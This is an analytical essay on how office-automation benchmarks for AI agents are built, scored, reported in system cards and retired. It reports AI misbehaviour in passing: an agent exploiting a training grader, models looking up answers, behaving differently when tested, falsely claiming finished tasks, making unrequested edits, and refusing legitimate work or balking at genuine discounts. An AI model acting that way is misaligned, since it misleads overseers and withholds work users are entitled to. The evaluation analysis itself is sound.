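If every task contains a distractor, an agent does well by distrusting anything unusual. Zapier says on its leaderboard that each simulated company contains traps, such as stale rows and near-duplicate names. In the renewal task, an agent can ignore every special discount without lowering its score, but an agent that suspicious would take up colleagues' time in a real sales office.

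Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewals contain a trap. A trusting agent avoids 30 of the 50 and never raises a false alarm. A suspicious agent avoids 45, but it also holds up 95 of the 950 ordinary renewals to query something harmless. On a benchmark of only trapped tasks, the suspicious agent scores 90% and the trusting agent 60%. In the office, the suspicious agent prevents 15 more mistakes but causes 95 interruptions, which take about 16 hours at ten minutes each.

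That may still be worthwhile. If each of the 15 mistakes would have given Northgate 40% off its $9,000 contract instead of 10%, the suspicion saves $40,500. If each would only have sent a quote to an old contact, which takes ten minutes to correct, the suspicion saves two and a half hours and isn't worth the trouble. Benchmark developers can't know these consequences, but they can report how often an agent raises false alarms.

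### Control tasks without a trap

To measure false alarms, where an agent balks when nothing is wrong, evaluators need control tasks that look like the other tasks but contain no trap. The clean versions from an ablation can serve as some of these controls.

The most useful controls contain something that resembles a trap but is genuine. In one version of the renewal task, the sales director has approved 40% off for Northgate, and the signed approval is in the customer's file. The correct quote is then $5,400, which would be a serious mistake in the original task. In another version, Northgate has two records because it has two branches, each with its own contract. An agent that has learned to always discard one of two similar records would leave a branch without a quote.

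On these tasks, the evaluator should count needless refusals, meaning legitimate actions that the agent declines or silently skips, and needless questions, meaning those the agent could have answered from the files. To measure delays, the evaluator can record how many steps and minutes the agent takes to reach a correct result, and compare successive versions of the same model. This comparison would show, for example, whether a new version that avoids more traps also takes twice as long over ordinary renewals.

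Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of traps avoided gives a combined score, which medical researchers call Youden's index. An agent that avoids 90% of traps but raises false alarms on 30% of controls scores 60 points. One that avoids 80% and raises false alarms on 5% scores 75, although it would score lower than the first on a benchmark with traps in every task. An agent that refuses everything scores zero. The two rates should still appear separately, because companies differ in how much each kind of mistake harms them.

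AutomationBench would need some changes before it could support all these counts. Under its standard instructions, the agent must not ask clarifying questions or mention items it has excluded, so needless questions and warnings would rarely appear. Shepard and Salimans provide 200 simple tasks without the usual noise, but these take only one or two steps and are easy to tell apart from the main tasks. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which is another reason to make the controls resemble the main tasks.

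Needless refusals do happen in other kinds of work. In a coding benchmark from the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a legitimate repair task phrased like a security report. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report. Ruby on Rails also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash refused a legitimate request to fix a security bug because of the report's wording. Each task was attempted only three times, so these cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

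Developers already run similar checks on chat requests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among recent models. These checks test whether a model mistakes a harmless question for a dangerous one, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the model would honour the sales director's discount.

### Training in the test environment

A simulated office can be used to train agents as well as score them. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop* describes how Zapier built the benchmark with Prime Intellect's software and then used the same environment for both scoring and training. Prime Intellect sells this kind of training infrastructure, so the account is partly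 an advertisement, but it also describes a failure that is useful to know about.

During one training run, the number of requests the agent made to the simulated applications fell almost to zero, while its reward stayed flat. An agent that makes no requests can't update a record or send an email, so the grader must have been rewarding something other than finished work. Zapier noticed the mismatch in the run's metrics and corrected the reward. Shepard and Salimans write that they found several common ways to exploit the grading through such runs and then blocked them.

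Prime Intellect doesn't say what the fault was. Partial credit could produce the same pattern, because some checks pass before the agent does anything. In the fire drill task, six of the 11 checks only require that something wrong has not happened. If a reward counted all 11 equally, an agent that did nothing would get 55% of it. Zapier suggests partial credit as a training reward, though not for its official score.

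Attacking a grader before release is good practice, and a training run is an efficient way to do it because nobody has to search for loopholes by hand. But it reveals only the loopholes that this particular model finds. Developers can also run deliberately bad strategies through the grader, which takes fewer resources. The Accio Team did this for the training tasks in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a small model for office work, and confirmed that doing nothing and other invalid outcomes earned lower grades than real solutions.

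### What counts as an unintended solution

In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, said that a solution undermines the validity of a score if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. The score then no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. NIST gives the example of Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of those answers, performance fell by about 15%.

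NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. Suppose the current record always comes first in the renewal benchmark's database. An agent that always picks the first record breaks no rule and deceives nobody, but it would beat a more careful agent that compares the dates and occasionally slips. The evaluator can remove this shortcut by shuffling the records. Zapier's published examples avoid a similar shortcut, picking whatever is newest, because the newest exchange rate is right in the Meridian task but the newest email is a decoy in the fire drill task.

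NIST's standard requires the evaluator to have stated what the benchmark is intended to measure. An agent that rejects every special discount has done what was asked if the renewal benchmark is described only as a test of resistance to fraudulent requests, but it has found an unintended solution if the benchmark is described as a test of whether an agent can run renewals unsupervised.

In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner of Surge AI blames developers' incentives as well as loopholes. According to Heiner, training towards a benchmark at first improves both the score and people's ratings of the model. Later the score keeps rising while the ratings level off and eventually fall. Marketing pressure gives a company reasons to continue anyway.

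In one of Heiner's examples, from AutomationBench, a check accepts a phone number in only one format, which the instructions don't specify. Claude Haiku and Claude Fable both score 20% on this task, although Heiner says Fable gets the number right 80% of the time. A model trained in this environment could learn the expected format and raise its score on the task from 20% to 80% without becoming more skilled.

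Surge AI has its own benchmarks that compete with Zapier's. It also sells training data, so it gains if customers conclude that cheap, synthetic tests are unreliable. The phone number example is still credible, because an exact-text check can easily reject a correct answer. The argument about falling human ratings needs more evidence, because Heiner illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure it for any office benchmark.

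### Public and held-out scores

Heiner also warns about memorised answers and recommends keeping a private set of tasks. He says Claude Opus, given the start of a task from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, can recite the rest word for word. A model that has memorised public tasks should do worse on private ones, so a gap between the two scores is a warning sign. But the gap has other possible causes, and Harvey's legal benchmark shows how hard they are to separate.

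Opus 5 passed 23.58% of the public legal tasks and 11.7% of Harvey's held-out tasks. If the second figure comes from a single run on 120 tasks, the model passed 14 of them and the 95% interval is about 7% to 19%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Harvey ran the held-out tasks itself, while Anthropic ran the public tasks in its own version of the harness, which replaced Harvey's six tools with a command line and a Python tool. Differences in tools and settings could raise or lower either score.

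The tasks in the two sets also differ. Opus 5 met about 94% of the criteria on both sets, which would be surprising if it had mainly memorised the public answers. The public result was consistent with about 22 independent requirements per task, and the same calculation gives about 35 for the held-out result. Longer rubrics in the held-out set, or mistakes spread more evenly over its tasks, would be enough to produce the gap. Memorisation is still possible, because a model that had memorised some public tasks would get full marks on those, and harder tasks elsewhere in the public set could bring its average back down.

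Scores on the public tasks haven't risen steadily with later models either. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released after Opus 5, passed 19.09% of those tasks.

For AutomationBench, the closest match is between public and held-out scores from July. The public scores for that month come from Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3, and the held-out scores come from Anthropic's July system card. *AssetForge* (Liu, Tang and Chen, 2026) collects the later public scores, which are for version 1.0.6 of the benchmark.

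| Model | Public, July | Public, version 1.0.6 | Held-out, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.2% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.1% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 50.3% | 26.0% |

In the last two columns, Opus 4.8 scores 24 points lower on the held-out tasks. Of those points, 14 separate two scores for the same model on the public tasks, so corrections to the benchmark or differences in setup must account for them. That leaves about 10 points. Some gap is expected, because Shepard and Salimans deliberately made the held-out tasks harder, using extra techniques so that a model couldn't succeed by mastering a few known kinds of difficulty.

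Fable 5's held-out score is less useful because, according to Anthropic, the model scored zero on AutomationBench tasks where its safeguards intervened. In a separate run by Artificial Analysis, another model had to step in on about 18% of the private tasks.

Evaluators could separate memorisation from difficulty by using a reference model trained before the public tasks came out. It can't have memorised them, so any drop on the held-out set shows how much harder that set is. Suppose the reference model passes 20% of public tasks and 12% of held-out ones in the same harness. Its odds of passing, p/(1 − p), fall by 45%, from 0.25 to about 0.14. A new model that passes 60% of the public tasks has odds of 1.5. If the extra difficulty reduces its odds by the same proportion, it should pass about 45% of the held-out tasks. A score of 44% would give no reason for concern, but 30% would suggest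 the public score is inflated.

Even a perfect match would not rule out every trick, because both halves of AutomationBench use the same simulated applications and many of the same kinds of trap. A habit that works on one half will often work on the other. Searching the training data for copied tasks would not rule out every trick either. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks, describes a training task that shares only 5.5% of its words in order with the original benchmark task but keeps what makes it difficult.

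### Whether the skill transfers

Developers who train on such tasks can reply that checking dates, senders and duplicates is a real skill. Companies also train new employees on practice cases to help them catch real fraudulent requests. The reply is right if the skill also improves work unlike the practice cases.

A transfer test would train two copies of the same model in the same environment, one on tasks with traps and the other on the same number of tasks without them, so that both learn the interface. Both copies would then work in a simulated office that neither has seen, with new applications, new kinds of trap and some control tasks. If the copy trained on traps avoids more of them than the other copy and raises no more false alarms, it has learned to check records. If it avoids more traps but also rejects genuine discounts, it has mostly learned to be suspicious.

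The new office has to differ in more than names. *Occamy-1.0* distinguishes three levels of variation between tasks. "Presentation" variation changes surface details such as names and dates. "Realization" variation calls for the same skills but changes the sources, tools and products. "Compositional" variation changes how the evidence, decisions and actions depend on one another. Renaming Northgate changes only the presentation. A task about paying a supplier whose bank details on file are outdated would be a fairer test of whether an agent has learned to check records.

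*AssetForge* includes part of such a test. Liu and colleagues trained a small open model on 6,000 synthetic tasks built with AutomationBench's simulated applications and types of check. One stock component of these tasks is an email or Slack message that can hold a company rule and its exceptions. They used two training sets, one with examples from GLM-5.3 and the other with examples from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They compared the training tasks with all 600 public tasks and found no copies or close paraphrases. They also tested the model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated applications.

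| Model | AutomationBench, public | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.3% | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| Trained with GLM-5.3 | 41.2% | 64.3% | 34.8% |
| Trained with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41.2% | 71.4% | 39.1% |

Some of what the models learned carried over to AppWorld, but much less than their AutomationBench scores suggest. Training eliminated 35% of the failures on AutomationBench and between 7% and 29% of those on AppWorld. The two trained models have the same AutomationBench score, yet one gained 11.9 points on AppWorld's normal tasks and the other 4.8. That difference is only 12 tasks out of 168, so a second run might narrow it, but it suggests that equal gains on one benchmark can come with unequal gains elsewhere.

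The AppWorld results don't show which skill transferred. The models may have become better at checking records, or simply at making API requests. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on tasks without traps and no count of false alarms. A quick first check would be to give their models the version of the renewal task that includes the sales director's signed approval, since an agent that had only learned to be suspicious would still quote Northgate $8,100.

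## Reporting the result in a system card

A system card usually gives a benchmark one short paragraph and one percentage. Two percentages can differ because the models differ, but also because of the harness, the metric, or the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Two of Anthropic's system cards disclose enough about these choices to show how much each one matters. The July 2026 card covers Claude Opus 5, and the September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity.

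### Scores that depend on the harness

Databricks, a data software company, created the public benchmark OfficeQA to represent its customers' document work. The agent has to find the right tables in 89,000 pages of old US Treasury Bulletins and calculate an answer from them. The distractors are whatever else the Treasury published in those pages. OfficeQA Pro is a harder subset of 133 questions.

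The September card reports a score of 67.1% for Mythos 5 on OfficeQA Pro and cites Databricks' measurement of 57.9% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model. The difference is 9.2 points, or about 12 questions. Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, whereas Databricks had the model read them as images. Fable 5.1, the newer model, scored 69.0% with extracted text, only 1.9 points more than Mythos 5. The safeguards also differed between the two tests, but questions about Treasury tables should rarely trigger a filter for biology or cyberattacks, so most of the 9.2-point gap probably comes from the harness.

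The lower score, on scanned documents, is more relevant to a company that works from scanned invoices, and the higher score, on extracted text, is more relevant to one that has already converted its files. Extracted text is better for measuring selection, because an agent working from scans can give a wrong answer by misreading a digit, even if it wasn't misled by a similar table.

In a post about its partnership with OpenAI, Databricks reports that GPT-5.5 scored 64.66% when it received the right documents and could search the web. It answered 86 of the 133 questions correctly and got 47 wrong, even though it didn't have to search the whole collection. This is close to a clean run, but measuring the effect of the distractors would also require GPT-5.5's score on the full collection with the same tools. The score also can't be used to rank GPT-5.5 against Fable 5, because Anthropic doesn't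 say whether Fable 5 received the right documents in Databricks' test.

A harness bug lowered Anthropic's earlier scores on GDP.pdf, the benchmark built from questions that models had failed. According to the July card, the harness had been truncating PDFs of more than 100 pages even when they were within the size limit. Fixing this raised scores significantly. Anthropic reran its older models and published the new scores, but didn't say how large the change was.

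A bug like this can make it look as if a distractor misled the model. Suppose an amendment on page 130 of a deed replaces a clause on page 20. A model that never receives the later pages will quote the old clause, and anyone reading its answer will assume it overlooked the amendment.

Anthropic's corrected harness still differs from Surge AI's. It shortens files that exceed the size limit, while Surge AI leaves them out, and its judge is Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic also runs the benchmark both with and without tools for running code and cropping images. The table shows the average share of requirements met:

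| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Fable 5 | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 84.8% |

Fable 5.1 leads Opus 4.8 by 7.9 points without tools and by 0.3 points with them. It comes first in one column and second to last in the other, so readers of a card that printed only one column could conclude that the new model reads documents better than Fable 5, or worse, depending on the column. Tools can have a much larger effect. On Chartography, Surge AI's test of reading specialised charts, they raised Fable 5.1's score from 42.6% to 86.2%.

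On Toolathlon, the benchmark of office and research tasks, the harness affected how many runs took place. The tasks draw on more than 600 tools in 32 applications, and each model attempts all 108 tasks three times, for 324 trials. Anthropic reports 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79.9% for Opus 4.8, but the public leaderboard lists 71.6% and 76.2%. Anthropic attributes the gap to null attempts, in which the benchmark developers' harness produced no record of any work. The leaderboard counts these as failures, and there were 8 for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 4.8.

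The July card slightly overstates the case when it says the gap comes "entirely" from null attempts. Leaving them out raises the leaderboard scores to about 73.4% and 78.9%, which explains 1.8 of the 3.1 points for Sonnet 5 and 2.7 of the 3.7 points for Opus 4.8. Noise between runs, which the card allows for, could explain the rest.

Leaving out a null attempt is right if the harness crashed before the model could act, but wrong if the model caused the crash with a malformed request. The cards don't give the cause. Anthropic did check its harness by replaying the developers' published runs through it, a good way to confirm that the same work gets the same grade. In that harness, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only two trials out of 324, so the treatment of 11 null attempts affects the score more than the upgrade does.

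### Runs that the safeguards stopped

Safety classifiers, programs that screen a model's requests and answers for dangerous content, sometimes stop harmless office work. An evaluator can count a stopped run as a failure, let another model finish it (a fallback), or switch the classifiers off. The September card has examples of all three.

On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 ran with its classifiers on, while the comparison models ran without them. Opus 4.8 took over part or all of the work in 11 trials, and the classifiers ended four more, which counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. If the four ended trials had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%. If the 11 trials involving Opus 4.8 also failed, and Fable 5.1 would have passed all 15 on its own, its score without interruptions would have been 82.4%. The results therefore can't show whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 5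 is better at these tasks when uninterrupted.

How stopped runs are scored matters more on AutomationBench. The September card reports held-out scores of 17.05% for Fable 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. When safeguards stopped Fable 5.1, a fallback model took over, whereas Fable 5 got zero on such tasks. The 14-point rise therefore reflects both a better model and a more generous scoring rule.

In Artificial Analysis' run, a fallback model stepped in on about 18% of private tasks. If safeguards stopped the same share in Zapier's run, and Fable 5 would have passed those tasks as often as the others, its score without interruptions would have been about 20.8%. On this rough estimate, the rule would account for about four of the 14 points. Readers of the AutomationBench paragraph wouldn't know to make this adjustment, because the explanation is in the caption of a chart about a different benchmark,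 six pages earlier.

Scoring a stopped task as zero is right for a customer whose software has no fallback, because the task would go unfinished, but wrong for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can tell a current record from a stale one. A score with fallback measures two models working together, so the card should report how much of the work the fallback model did. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. Both figures are useful because even one fallback turn may be the one in which the agent picks the customer record.

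A model's name alone doesn't show any of this. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* includes the fallback and the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses, in the model's label. This is sensible because even developers can mix up configurations. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and changed the effort level behind one result from "max" to "high".

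Later releases still need such labels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are again one underlying model with different safeguards. According to the summary of its system card, Opus 5.5 temporarily has a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. The same model could therefore score higher later just because the classifiers had improved.

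In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI treats the model's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risks. A benchmark of office tasks would usually need a separate test, because extra computation can change how many records an agent checks.

### What the percentage counts

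The cards report the mean criterion-pass rate for GDP.pdf, which makes the benchmark look far closer to solved than Surge AI's all-pass rate does. Anthropic states the change but gives no reason, and still uses the all-pass rate for legal work and AutomationBench. The GDP.pdf average also covers only completed runs, whereas on OfficeQA a run that reaches the output limit counts as wrong.

A system card can also label a score as the wrong metric. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks that an agent performs on a virtual computer with a mouse and keyboard. The July card reports a score of 70.57% for Opus 5 as a first-attempt success rate. In September, Anthropic retested the model on a corrected version of the tasks and reported an average credit of 75.4% for the steps completed and a strict pass rate of 39.6%. The July score is much closer to the average credit than to the pass rate, so it was probably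 average credit too. A reader who trusted the label would have thought that Opus 5 finished about seven in ten tasks, when it probably finished closer to four in ten.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Of the five models in the September card's Toolathlon table, Fable 5.1 has the lowest share of tasks passed at least once in three tries (81.5%) but is tied for the highest share passed all three times (73.1%).

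Relative scores mislead readers who compare one card with another. On AA-Briefcase, the July card gives Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1720, and the September card gives the newer Fable 5.1 a rating of 1694. By September Opus 5's rating had fallen to 1685, so Fable 5.1 was rated higher, although it looks worse when readers compare the two cards.

A system card should also define its margins of error. On Harvey's legal benchmark, the September card reports an all-pass rate of 19.09% ± 0.92 over five runs, without saying what the 0.92 is. If it is the standard deviation of the five scores, the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the mean; if it is the standard error, the interval extends about 2.6 points. Neither interval would reflect the uncertainty from the choice of legal tasks.

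### What remains for the model

A difference in scores is good evidence about the models when the harness, safeguards and metric are the same. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on GDP.pdf without tools, 83.4% to 77.5%, is a reasonable example, because Anthropic reran the older model after fixing the bug. Another is the legal benchmark, where Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 attempted the same 1,235 public tasks with the same reduced set of tools and the same judge, and both had a fallback. Fable 5.1 scored about 4.5 points lower, so it seems to be worse at completing these legal tasks, although it is the newer and more expensive class of model.

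The held-out legal scores are harder to compare. The July card used Harvey's own results, but the September card used Artificial Analysis' results for all models. Fable 5.1 scored 19.09% on the public tasks in Anthropic's run and 16.7% on the held-out tasks in Artificial Analysis' run, which used a lower effort setting and a different harness. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.1 had memorised public tasks.

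### What the cards say about distractors

Each card describes AutomationBench's distractors in one clause, as material planted to mislead the agent, which it must avoid. Neither account of the benchmark includes an example, a human baseline, a count of the distractors that agents fell for, or a result with the distractors removed. The description is accurate, but readers could easily mistake the score for a measure of resistance to distractors, when an agent can fail for many other reasons.

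A finding elsewhere in the September card complicates this reading. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The 40% discount email in the renewal task contains such a claim. Yet Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, beats Opus 5 on AutomationBench, 31.4% to 26.9%. Both results can be right, because Fable 5.1 may be better at finding endpoints and completing long lists, and those gains may outweigh a weakness in refusing bad requests. A company that cares mostly about unauthorised discounts could not see that weakness from a single pass rate.

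There is slightly more evidence that OfficeQA is valid, but it is in Databricks' publications, not in the cards. Without the documents, the models Databricks tested answered only about 2% of the questions correctly, so they couldn't rely on memory. This result doesn't show that the Treasury Bulletins are typical of company files. heise online's *Confronting Reality* questions how well a single collection can represent the variety of companies' internal information, and the bulletins presumably contain few of the duplicate customer records and half-finished drafts found in a sales office's files.

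Developers who report dozens of benchmarks in a system card could reasonably say they can't collect human baselines for each one, since those take experts weeks. They have less reason to skip runs without distractors. The July card lists a cost of $0.89 per task for Opus 5 on AutomationBench at medium effort, so running all 600 public tasks would cost about $530 at that rate. Someone would first have to prepare versions without distractors, but Zapier could do that once for every developer.

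### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a card should report, with example entries for an invented benchmark of 200 renewal tasks.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Benchmark version 1.2; the model as released on 1 December |
| Public or held-out set | Held-out; no task published before the test |
| Harness | The benchmark developer's own, unmodified; customer files supplied as text |
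| Tools | Database search, file reader and email; no web access |
| Effort setting | High, with a limit of 50 steps |
| Metric | All-pass rate of 45%; mean criterion-pass rate of 78% |
| Runs and interval | One run; 95% interval of 38% to 52% for the all-pass rate, reflecting the number of tasks |
| Excluded tasks | Four of an original 204, removed before testing because of faulty answer keys |
| Safeguards | On, with no fallback; they stopped three runs, which count as failures |
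| Results without distractors | 60% on clean tasks; 54% with harmless padding of the same length |

These entries show that the three stopped runs lowered the score by at most 1.5 points, and that the agent failed 40% of the tasks even when nothing in the files was misleading.

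## Deciding whether to keep or retire the benchmark

For each new system card, a developer has to decide which benchmarks to keep. The selection changes quickly. In the 39 days between its July card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic dropped at least eight tests from the contents list and added five. It kept AutomationBench, GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase.

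### Reasons to keep it

A benchmark on which models still score differently helps buyers choose between them. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Opus 5 at 1223 with low effort, 1470 with medium effort and 1720 with maximum effort. On the usual Elo scale, the maximum-effort work would beat the low-effort work about 95% of the time. A company can weigh that advantage against the price of $17.79 per task at maximum effort. But scores can also differ for bad reasons, such as when one model has learned a format that the grader scores higher.

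Office work involves clutter, and a system card with no cluttered tests wouldn't show readers how well a model handles it. That is a good reason to include some test of this kind, but not to keep any particular one. In Hua and Lian's experiment with a pharmaceutical company's files, ordinary clutter mainly made the evidence harder to find and did little to mislead agents that had found it. A developer could reasonably replace a test full of planted decoys with one that uses files like those.

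Running the same test on each new model also shows progress, as long as the test and the setup don't change. AutomationBench scores have shifted slightly even for models whose names stayed the same. Between Anthropic's July and September cards, the score listed for Opus 5 rose from 26.0% to 26.9%, and the score listed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 18.1% to 19.6%. These shifts are small compared with Fable 5.1's lead over its predecessor, but they are large enough to make a one-point improvement meaningless.

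The series would be more useful if it tracked kinds of failure as well as pass rates. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. When AutomationBench came out, the leading models made such claims in most of their failures. Counting these false claims again for each new model would be a good check on Anthropic's own behavioural tests.

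The last argument for keeping a benchmark is that developers choose the tests in their own cards, so they can drop one because a new model does badly on it. The September card includes several results that a developer trying to hide poor scores might have left out. Fable 5.1 scored 54.7% on SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding test that includes screenshots, while the older Opus 5 scored 59.4%. On the main part of FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% at medium effort, while its predecessor's best score was 53.5%.

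FrontierCode is a useful precedent for office benchmarks because Fable 5.1's low score came partly from doing more than the task asked. At higher effort settings, the model sometimes made small, unrequested changes to files outside the task, and the grader treats any such change as a failure. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, but it reported the scores from the unmodified test and explained the problem. Readers learn more from that report than they would if Anthropic had removed the test or added the instruction without disclosing it.

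### Reasons to retire it

If a score mostly reflects the author's traps, it has little value as a measure of office work. An ablation and an expert review of the distractors can show whether a benchmark has this problem. The concern is a reason to run these checks, and it justifies retiring the benchmark only if they confirm the problem and the owner can't fix it, or if nobody will run them.

Faulty tasks are a more serious problem, and they are common even in well-regarded tests. Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements in CritPt, a set of 71 research problems in physics, after reviewers flagged them as ambiguous, underspecified or mistyped. Anthropic also excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation, because the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. The owner of an office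 benchmark can do the same check by running a reference solution through the grader.

Faults like these usually call for repair, and the repairs should reach everyone who uses the test. In BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Anthropic found and corrected a typo that had swapped all four camera positions in the instructions, and the public version now includes the correction. The corrected version of CritPt, by contrast, is internal, so scores on it aren't comparable with other developers' scores on the original.

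Some faults remain in a benchmark because they affect only unusually thorough work. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the hidden tests often fit a single reference solution. When Anthropic reviewed failed attempts, it found that Fable 5.1 had sometimes lost credit for valid solutions that were at least as rigorous as the reference, for example because they checked their inputs. Anthropic kept the benchmark and disclosed the problem. That is reasonable for a while, but if better models increasingly fail for this reason, scores will eventually fall as the work improves.

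Leaked answers are a harder problem to fix. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions, has a model review every transcript, and counts an answer as wrong if the tested model took it from such a source. These measures help when a model looks up answers during the test, but once the answers are in its training data, the benchmark's owner needs new tasks.

A better test may also exist. Hong's trials on Epoch AI's own work measure what an employer wants to know more directly than any simulated office does. But a small set of tasks from one research organisation can't replace hundreds of tasks in sales, finance and support. Before switching, a developer should check that the new test catches the important failures the old one caught, such as sending a quote to a contact who has left.

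Finally, readers may take a low score to mean that AI can't do office work. Benchmark authors sometimes encourage this reading by presenting low scores as a merit. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) calls its test "a true frontier-level benchmark" on which even the best model scores just 12%. That figure doesn't mean that a model can do about an eighth of the work in the fields the test covers, just as 31.4% on AutomationBench doesn't mean that it can do a third of an office job. Retiring low-scoring tests would create the opposite mistake, because a card with only high scores would make models look ready for work they can't yet finish. It would be better to print the human score and the score without distractors beside the headline figure.

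### When models become indistinguishable

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studies how benchmarks lose the ability to separate models. It calls a benchmark saturated if its top models have statistically similar scores that are close to the highest achievable, and stagnated if those scores are similar but could still improve a lot.

To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They first estimate the standard error of the difference, then divide the difference by it, and finally turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

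SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

Here m is the square root of the number of test questions, which keeps the size of the test from dominating the result. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, and expert-written ones were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

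Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation. A held-out set can still prevent memorisation, but this result gives owners little reason to expect it to extend a benchmark's useful life. The evidence is thin because only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. The sample also leaves out AutomationBench, GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, so its percentages are weak evidence of how soon office benchmarks will saturate.

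One limit of the index is that it can show very high saturation even when the best model fails most of the tasks, as it does for GDP.pdf. The top three models on Surge AI's leaderboard score 35%, 34.2% and 33.2%. With the third score in place of the fifth, and 100 questions, the index is about 0.99. Using the full 100 questions for m instead of the square root still gives 0.93. Both values count as very high saturation.

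This is because the formula contains only the gap between the top models. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest achievable one, so the index doesn't show whether models have mastered a test or are all stuck on it. They acknowledge that high index values can occur at low scores. For GDP.pdf, "stagnated" is the better description, and the cause could be a weakness the models share, faulty questions or too few questions.

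AutomationBench, by contrast, was still separating models in September. That month's card lists held-out scores of 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Opus 5 between them. If the held-out set has 657 tasks, like Artificial Analysis' private version, the index for these three models is about 0.38, which is moderate. If m is instead the full number of tasks, the index is practically zero.

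Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark once the saturation index stays high. They also point out that saturation can be good news. Models that reach the top of a valid test have probably mastered the task, and the developer can move on.

### What left the cards and what stayed

High scores probably explain some, but not all, of the changes in Anthropic's cards. The table compares Opus 5's July scores on tests that Anthropic dropped with its scores on some that Anthropic kept.

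| Test | What it covers | Opus 5, July | In the September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 96.0% | No |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 90.8% | No |
| MCP Atlas | Using many software tools | 85.8% | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 97.5% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixing bugs in nine programming languages | 89.5% | Yes |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 26.0% | Yes |

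Anthropic also dropped DeepSearchQA, which tests exhaustive web research. In the September card's summary of its evaluations, Anthropic gives no reason for the removals, including the reduction from four SWE-bench variants to three. Saturation would be a natural reason to drop SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp, on which GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.4 points behind Opus 5, but Anthropic kept ARC-AGI-1, on which all four models in the summary score between 96.5% and 98.5%.

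Leaks don't explain the pattern either. Anthropic had to block websites that discuss BrowseComp's questions, but it did the same for Humanity's Last Exam and kept that test. MCP Atlas still had room for improvement, with about one task in seven unsolved. Perhaps Anthropic considered MCP Atlas redundant because it kept Toolathlon, which also tests work with many tools. But readers can't rule out that Fable 5.1 did badly on one of the removed tests.

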